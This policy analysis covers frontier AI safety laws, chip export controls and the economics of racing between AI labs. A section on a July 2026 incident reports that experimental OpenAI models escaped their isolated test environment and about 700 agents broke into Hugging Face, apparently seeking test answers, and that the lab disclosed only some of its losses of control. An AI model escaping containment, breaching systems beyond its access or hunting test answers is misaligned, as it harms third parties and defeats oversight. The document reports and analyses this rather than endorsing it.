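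Still, a law that only holds firms to their existing promises can have an effect that is hard to see. A lab under pressure from a rival might otherwise quietly skip a test that its framework requires, but under the law it has to run the test or publicly admit that it has changed its policy. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) endorses mandatory transparency as a starting point partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. If the law is preventing such lapses, the firm's conduct stays the same, so a before-and-after comparison would find no effect.

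### Europe's training-data summaries

The best evidence on compliance comes from Europe, where developers must publish summaries of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, searched for these summaries around August 2, when the EU gained the power to fine developers (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. It excluded older models that have until 2027 to comply.

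If each summary covered one model, companies would have complied for about two-thirds of the models. The real share could be higher, since some companies, including Google, cover a whole family of models in one document. The count of missing summaries is also preliminary. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the more prominent GPT-5.6 Sol. That omission might be allowed if Sol is a modified version of Luna.

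The summaries that did exist were mostly poor. Of the 38 the researchers graded, most got a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version, so nobody could check which pages it contained. No developer listed the websites its own software had collected, although the official template calls for them. Several summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them almost by accident. Among Chinese developers, only MiniMax appeared to have published one.

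The researchers conclude that most firms treated the requirements as a formality. That fairly describes the documents, but legal risk could also explain some of their vagueness. Publishers and authors are suing AI firms over training data, and a precise list of websites would give them evidence. A firm's lawyers might reasonably accept a mediocre grade from an auditor to avoid another copyright suit.

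Firms appear to have an uneven record of keeping promises that had no law behind them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023. The average score was just over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights. The scores used only public information, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would also have scored zero. CSIS cites a Midas Project scorecard on the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, which gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading labs a C or worse.

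The European results don't look much better than these, although the graders used different standards and the promises covered different things. The clearest sign that the law mattered is that many developers produced a summary only as the power to fine them approached, even though the duty to publish had applied to new models since August 2025. The threat of fines seems much better at getting firms to publish a document than at making the document useful. Writing the summary need not delay a model, because a firm can do it during training or testing.

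### Leading models below the threshold

A more basic weakness of SB 53 and the RAISE Act is that they may not apply to many of the best models. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fall below the laws' 10^26-operation threshold.

SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. The act covers any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and "most" suggests that a few Claude models exceed it. But the main duties apply model by model. For a Claude model below the threshold, the act doesn't require a risk summary at launch or an assessment of internal use, and it encourages incident reports without requiring them. The whistleblower protection is broader and covers dangers from any of the developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size.

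Anthropic publishes safety reports for its models anyway, so the gap in SB 53 may make little difference to what the public sees today. But the reports are still voluntary for most of these models, so California couldn't use SB 53 to object if Anthropic or a rival stopped publishing them.

SB 53's threshold is 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If a lab uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies. The definition doesn't mention the computing power used to train a larger model that produced some of the training data, so a distilled model could stay below the threshold while having many of the larger model's abilities.

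Outsiders can't easily tell which models are covered. CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, counted only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. All three were far from the best available by then. About 15 more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, so even a careful outsider could misjudge whether a model crosses the threshold.

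Lowering the American threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations would raise the number of covered models on that list from three to about 18. This would help for a while, but any fixed threshold would become outdated if better methods kept reducing the computing power needed to match an existing model. If the requirement fell to a third each year, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would need only 10^26 a year later and about 3 × 10^25 a year after that. The EU's AI Office can respond by designating a smaller model as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but it can't make the changes itself.

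Firms are unlikely to be keeping training runs below 10^26 operations to avoid the law. A lab that cut a run short would avoid some paperwork but risk losing customers to a better model. A more plausible explanation is that labs have become more efficient, as they would have without SB 53.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

An attack in July 2026 showed another gap. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. About 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days, apparently looking for the test answers. They got into five customer datasets.

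SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage was also far below $1 billion. The best argument that OpenAI had to report it is that the act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the test wasn't designed to provoke such behavior. It is debatable whether the agents' conduct met that description. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly within days, and in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

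On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that are much older and more general than frontier-safety laws and have no compute threshold. One bans unfair and misleading business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance.

The complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable. It says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own safety policies while assuring the public that its testing was strictly controlled. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according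 to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. OpenAI's point about other labs is a good argument for rules that cover every lab, but a weaker defense against the claim that it misled people, which depends on what OpenAI itself told the public.

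California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so the total fine depends on how a court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, but $5 billion if the court found that OpenAI had misled a million people and counted each person as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

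The court order California wants could affect the pace of development more than the money. California objects in its complaint to how OpenAI removes safeguards from models during experiments and training, a stage that few rules cover. An outright ban on removing them would be a mistake, since nobody can measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. An order to test such models only in properly isolated systems would be easier to defend. It could still slow research, because engineers would have to build those systems and agents would lose some internet access.

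OpenAI had already begun making changes of this kind by August, so the lawsuit can't have caused them. The attack is the obvious cause, though OpenAI may also have wanted to be in a better position if somebody sued.

California may also add to its laws. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend whether to require independent checks, auditors based inside the labs, emergency shutdown powers and broader incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Moses notes that current state law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release.

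### Has development slowed?

Development has not visibly slowed since these laws took effect. Anthropic is a useful case because it releases flagship models regularly. The table lists models that were its most capable at launch, at least for coding. It stops in June 2026, when the export-control directive disrupted Anthropic's releases.

| Model | First release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
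| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (selected partners only) | April 7, 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | 63 |

The average gap between releases was 62 days for the three releases before SB 53 took effect and 66 days for the three after. The EU's duties began on August 2, 2025, and the first two gaps after Opus 4.1 were shorter than the one before it.

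Measures of capability don't show a slowdown either. The faster growth in Epoch AI's index began in 2024, before any of these duties applied. METR found that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed in the year to October 2026, which includes the first nine months of SB 53 and the first two months of EU enforcement.

This rules out a large slowdown at Anthropic, but not a small one. The gaps in the table vary by up to 20 days for reasons unrelated to regulation, so a law that added three or four days to each release would be undetectable. Development might also have sped up slightly more without the laws. Firms had three months between SB 53's signing and the date it took effect, so they probably did some of the compliance work in the "before" period.

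The most direct evidence of delayed development comes from OpenAI. In August 2026, it announced that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it could introduce stronger security controls, and that tightening security for training and evaluation had taken "substantial engineering work".

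SB 53 may have contributed, because it requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, which calls for safeguards during development once a model becomes that dangerous. But a possible $1 million fine is unlikely to have been decisive. OpenAI's models had attacked another company the month before, and carrying on as usual with a stronger one would have been reckless.

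## Have chip export controls slowed Chinese AI developers?

US export controls have left Chinese developers with far less computing power than their American rivals. This has probably slowed them, but nobody has measured by how much. The best Chinese models trail by roughly two to eight months, depending on the test, and the lag has tended to shrink. The clearest reports of delays came only in November 2026.

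### What the United States restricts

In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the best AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, or advanced chipmaking equipment. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market. Commerce banned those a year later, so Nvidia designed an even weaker chip, the H20.

Policy has gone back and forth since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains. The framework would have let countries from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The Trump administration restricted H20 exports to China in April, dropped the framework in May, and eased the H20 restriction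 that summer.

In 2026 the US also allowed sales of the H200, a stronger chip, in return for 25% of the revenue, but Nvidia's most advanced chips, Blackwell and Rubin, remain off limits (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). Licenses require that the sales not materially delay American orders and that total shipments to China not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

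Until recently the controls mostly restricted where chips went, not who used them, so a Chinese firm could legally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The rule also requires new licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

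### From fewer chips to slower progress

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are aimed at AI rather than semiconductors. A lab needs chips to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that experiments take most of a lab's computing budget, so a chip shortage means fewer discoveries as well as smaller training runs. A lab that can serve fewer customers also earns less to spend on its next model. A chip shortage therefore affects development directly, unlike a review before release.

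Chinese AI developers are severely short of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This figure excludes rented and smuggled chips.

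Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled chips at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total. Including them would raise China's share to about 8% and its total to about 2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had more than that, judging by Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Lower revenue may also contribute to this gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so they might buy fewer chips even without the controls. But the controls still seem to be holding them back, because few people would smuggle chips if Chinese firms could legally buy all they could afford.

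A lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power needn't be many years behind. As a rough calculation, suppose both labs' computing power triples each year, while better methods cut the computing power needed to match a given model to a third each year. The smaller lab's effective computing power then grows ninefold each year, so it matches its rival's models about a year late.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, could shorten this lag considerably. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that it can make computing power several times more effective. If the gain is fivefold, the tenfold shortage becomes a twofold one, and the lag falls to under four months. Losing distillation would then add about nine months to the lab's lag, compared with about four months for losing half its chips.

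### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of China's lag measure the time since an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, against 368 for the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

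The table compares this with estimates from Epoch AI, the US government's testing center CAISI (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 465*.

| Models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
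| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking tests only | 4 to 7 months | AISI, in Clark |
| Kimi K3, when its weights came out | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | 64 days | Raschka |

The measured gap between models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, which developers can more easily train for. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But in a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

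Measuring the gap in months can also make Chinese models seem to be catching up when they aren't. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's o3 had passed DeepSeek's score in April, more than seven months earlier. Epoch AI reports a similar gap since January 2026, with the best open-weight models 8 points behind on average. But those 8 points amount to only four months, probably because the leaders now gain points faster. Each score could be off by about three points, so this comparison can't rule out some real catching up.

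All these estimates also leave out unreleased models like Anthropic's, so Chinese labs may be further behind in development than in releases.

### Reports of delays in late 2026

Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One of them partly blamed OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation, which are company measures, not export controls. The same person thought the new chip rule could delay the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects to release major models every year or more, instead of every six months, if it loses its overseas computing power.

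Counting releases alone would miss the delay to GLM-5.5, because Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5.

EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent also said in November that its next model would be late, and that Alibaba expected slower cloud growth over the coming year. It includes an analyst's view that the chip controls were responsible. As with the European delays, regulation may not be the whole explanation, but Tencent and Alibaba have little to gain from telling investors about problems they don't have.

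Some Chinese executives were already worried before the new rule. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that by April 2026 Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, had said the gap with the United States might be widening.

### Did the controls fail?

Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) suggests that the controls may have sped up Chinese AI development by forcing China to build cheaper and more self-sufficient technology. After three years of tightening, they write, Chinese models were at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. Stanford's AI Index puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026).

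But a shrinking gap doesn't show whether the controls slowed Chinese developers, because it might have shrunk faster without them. Suppose the gap fell from seven months to four. The controls preserved three months of the American lead if the gap would otherwise have fallen to one month, but none if it would have fallen to four anyway.

More chips would probably have helped Chinese developers. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If a third of China's computing power came from smuggled chips, Chinese progress partly reflects weak enforcement and doesn't show that developers could have done as well without those chips.

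But having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a leading model. Amazon, which isn't subject to these controls, makes the best American open-weight model, Ergo. Raschka found that Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, almost twice Kimi's lag. Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot did into Kimi, but talent and strategy also matter.

The November rule could provide a better test because Chinese labs all face the same American safeguards against distillation, but some rely more than others on chips abroad. If the labs that rely most on chips abroad fall behind other Chinese labs over the next year, the loss of those chips is the likely reason. If Moonshot loses its overseas computing power and still releases a major model every six months, the argument that the controls slow Chinese labs will be much weaker.

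A large shipment of H200s would have let researchers test the effect of looser controls by seeing whether the labs that received them caught up. But according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing discouraged its labs from buying them to steer demand toward Chinese chips. China's own policy therefore caused some of the shortage in 2026.

### Which changes in strategy did the controls cause?

Smuggling is the simplest case, because there is little reason to smuggle a chip that is legal to buy. The amount is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Another clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to China Money Network, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled chips to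 build a model, but Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched".

The controls are probably also the main reason Chinese firms train models abroad. A firm might put some servers overseas anyway to be near foreign customers, but it would have much less reason to train there if it could buy the same chips at home. A White House adviser said in summer 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI computing power by more than 60%.

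China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese AI firms a stronger reason to buy domestic chips. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power after Washington restricted the H20. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and says its main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. Domestic chips may still be good enough for some large models. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware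 Claims* examines.

Export controls have probably strengthened Chinese developers' existing incentive to design efficient models. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with roughly a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI guesses OpenAI used for o1. Epoch AI thinks scarcity pushes labs to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computing power. However, American labs also want cheaper training, and a Chinese start-up with little revenue would have had to economize even without the controls.

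The link between chip controls and open-weight release is the weakest. Meta published the weights of its Llama models without facing such a chip shortage. Baidu cited DeepSeek's example when it gave up its commitment to closed models, while Alibaba has moved toward closed releases under the same US controls. The controls may have an indirect effect, because a lab without enough chips to serve millions of customers loses less income by letting others run its model. American restrictions have also helped developers market open models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June directive that shut off Anthropic's models, and promoted it as available across borders.

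### China's own rules on releases

Chinese developers must also pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a generative AI service to the public. More than 700 models had completed this filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. That is about 25 models a month since the rules took effect in August 2023.

There is little public evidence on how long the filing delays a launch. In the best-known case, Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, when regulators approved the first group of services. Baidu may have needed some of those five months to improve the product, and later filings may have gone faster.

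The filing rule applies to public services, so it directly affects availability in China, not development. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that such reviews can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The 700 filings support this, although the count excludes any services that were still waiting or that companies had abandoned.

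## Why does competition make caution costly, and would a common rule help?

A firm that slows down to make its models safer loses customers and part of its lead, while its rivals share the benefit. A common rule limiting every competing firm at once would remove much of this disadvantage. But the rule would have to be enforceable, and foreign developers might take the lead while American firms waited.

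### A race that neither firm wants

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100. If they develop at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning it, but a fast firm beats a slow one 80% of the time. If both go slow, the chance of a disaster that ruins both firms is 10%, and each firm that goes fast adds 20 percentage points to that chance.

| | Firm B goes slowly | Firm B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
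| **Firm A goes slowly** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 14, B gets 56 |
| **Firm A goes fast** | A gets 56, B gets 14 | A gets 25, B gets 25 |

A fast firm with a slow rival, for example, has an 80% chance of winning and a 70% chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is 80% × 70% × 100, or 56. Whatever B does, A gains 11 by going fast, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and get 25 each, although each would get 45 if both went slowly. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

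The result depends on speed greatly improving a firm's chance of winning. If a fast firm beat a slow one only 60% of the time, going fast against a slow rival would be worth 42 instead of 56, and both firms would slow down without any rule. The same would happen if each fast firm added 40 percentage points to the chance of disaster, because going fast against a slow rival would then be worth only 40. The example also assumes that the firms choose once and can't make binding promises.

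A fine for going fast of more than 11% of the whole market's value would make both firms slow down, and neither would have to pay it. California's $1 million penalty would be large enough only if the market were worth less than about $9 million.

### Gan's model of three labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, develops a more detailed version with three labs. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

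Three labs are competing for a commercial prize that only one will win, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Going slowly reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime, so the labs know more when they reach the most dangerous stages.

A lab that spends a share x of its computing power on research finishes after T months, where

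e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1).

Here x₀ and T₀ are the share and time at full speed, which Gan sets at 50% and 18 months. The exponent ε is 0.5, so a lab needs four times the computing power to double its pace. The lab's research capacity grows at rate γ, doubling every year.

At full speed, capacity grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.83, in 18 months. If the lab halves its research share to 25%, then under the formula, capacity must grow by a factor of 1 + √2 × 1.83, or 3.59, which takes 22.1 months. Halving research therefore delays the lab by about four months. The delay is short because the slower lab reaches each later stage with more chips.

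The common rule in the model is the research share that would be best for the three labs together.

| Who slows down | Research share | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One lab | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | 69 (rivals about 20) | 57% |
| Every lab, by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Every lab, with no maximum delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule does, because the other two labs continue to create danger and slow down only from 50% to 35%. Few boards would approve such restraint, since it also cuts the cautious lab's chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1%, by the model's formulas.

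Competing labs stop adding delay while more delay would still do a lot of good. At the 50% share, one more month of delay by all three labs would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to about 27%, an 8.3% cut in what Gan calls cumulative hazard. Under a common rule, the labs would keep adding months until the next one cut the hazard by only 0.25%, which is the cost of waiting a month at 3% annual interest.

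The gap between 0.25% and 8.3% has two causes. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, which adds 0.5 points, and the contest for the prize adds the other 7.5. The chance of catastrophe can't be divided in the same proportions, because each cause makes the other worse. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after labs already count all the danger they create closes only 39%.

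### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, and chose the strength of competition so that racing labs would settle on it. The model therefore can't show that real labs are racing this hard.

The 69 months is a real result, but the rule behind it is extreme, since spending 0.06% of computing power on capability research is close to banning it. The labs' computing power would still double every six months, reaching about 2,900 times its starting level. It is hard to see who would pay for that growth if AI barely improved for years, and the model doesn't count income from customers. The rule with a maximum delay of 12 months is a better guide to what a government might attempt.

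The model also fails if a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months or carry a risk of catastrophe below about 12%, because no strength of contest then makes the labs choose a 50% share. The risk limit matters because surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that a full-speed takeoff should be riskier than those general estimates. At a starting risk of 25%, the model still works, and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%.

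All of this also depends on safety research progressing while the labs wait. If it didn't progress, a delay would only prolong the time people lived with dangerous AI, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

The labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and can't react to each other. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms set their own speed toward a safety threshold that keeps rising. According to Gan's summary, the firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, much as in the two-firm table. Hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain, presumably because a firm can't respond to an advance it doesn't know about. Real labs have hidden capabilities too. Outsiders learned how capable Anthropic's three unreleased models were because Anthropic chose to publish the chart.

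### Two labs that slowed down anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed parts of their development without waiting for a common rule. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* says the company's largest planned run was still on hold while smaller ones continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not previously paused development over safety concerns.

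OpenAI paused some AI training, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability as reasons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that the company would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

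Anthropic didn't follow at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. The rival in the two-firm table behaves the same way, although Anthropic may also have been right about its guardrails.

The pause doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had launched Astra by September 11, and that demand was so heavy it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

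On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the "quality of its alignment", meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to safety and security work.

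Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable, although safety and security staff can use it. The company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

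The pause in releases keeps new models from customers but not from Anthropic's researchers. The postponed training run, the 14-day wait and moving 100 people all affect development directly, and the staff move could easily outlast the other measures.

In Gan's model, finishing six weeks behind two equal rivals lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 31%. Anthropic's actual loss could be smaller, because it can use the chips for other work in the meantime. Investors didn't seem alarmed either. According to Parekh, Anthropic's share price was up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

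Caution can also bring commercial benefits that neither the table nor Gan's model includes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract good staff and rivals copy those practices to compete for the same people. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. The evidence is Amodei's own account, but OpenAI's behavior partly fits it, since employees had been resigning and warning the public before Altman raised the idea of a wider pause.

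One lab can therefore delay briefly without falling far behind its rivals, but a much longer delay could put it well behind because, in Amodei's view, the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Could the labs simply agree?

By August, all the frontier AI companies had signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to Axios. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult. Amodei likewise argued that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

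The agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, is the federal commitment behind the audits mentioned earlier. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further oversight. The Accord has no penalties and does not limit the pace of development.

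Gan concludes that more safety research won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. Faster capability research could also cancel some of the safety benefit. If every lab in the model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. Risk would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their speed. But this would leave no computing power for customers, which no real lab could afford, so real labs would probably speed up less than those in the model.

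A voluntary agreement on development speed would be fragile because each lab would gain by secretly breaking it. It could also be illegal. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to AP. They allege that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

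Similar public statements don't prove an agreement, and the labs' actions don't look closely coordinated. OpenAI paused in August, when Anthropic saw no need to, and Anthropic postponed its training run three months later. The subscribers' concern about harm is still reasonable, because if competing labs agreed to improve their products more slowly, customers would pay the same price for a worse product.

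Gan thinks regulators can reasonably distinguish a safety standard from an agreement on prices or output, but says the model doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A law could avoid most of the antitrust problem, since firms can obey the same statute without making a deal with each other.

### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's proposals became much stricter during 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* that June, he compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed letting the government block or reverse a release. Independent testers would examine models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Like the two-month review in the earlier example, the proposal would mainly have delayed releases.

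The November proposal would also affect development. It has five principles and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a release or a training run |
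| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators inside each lab with access like an employee's |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait before a significantly more capable model can help build the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability levels that a lab may not pass without matching safety and security |

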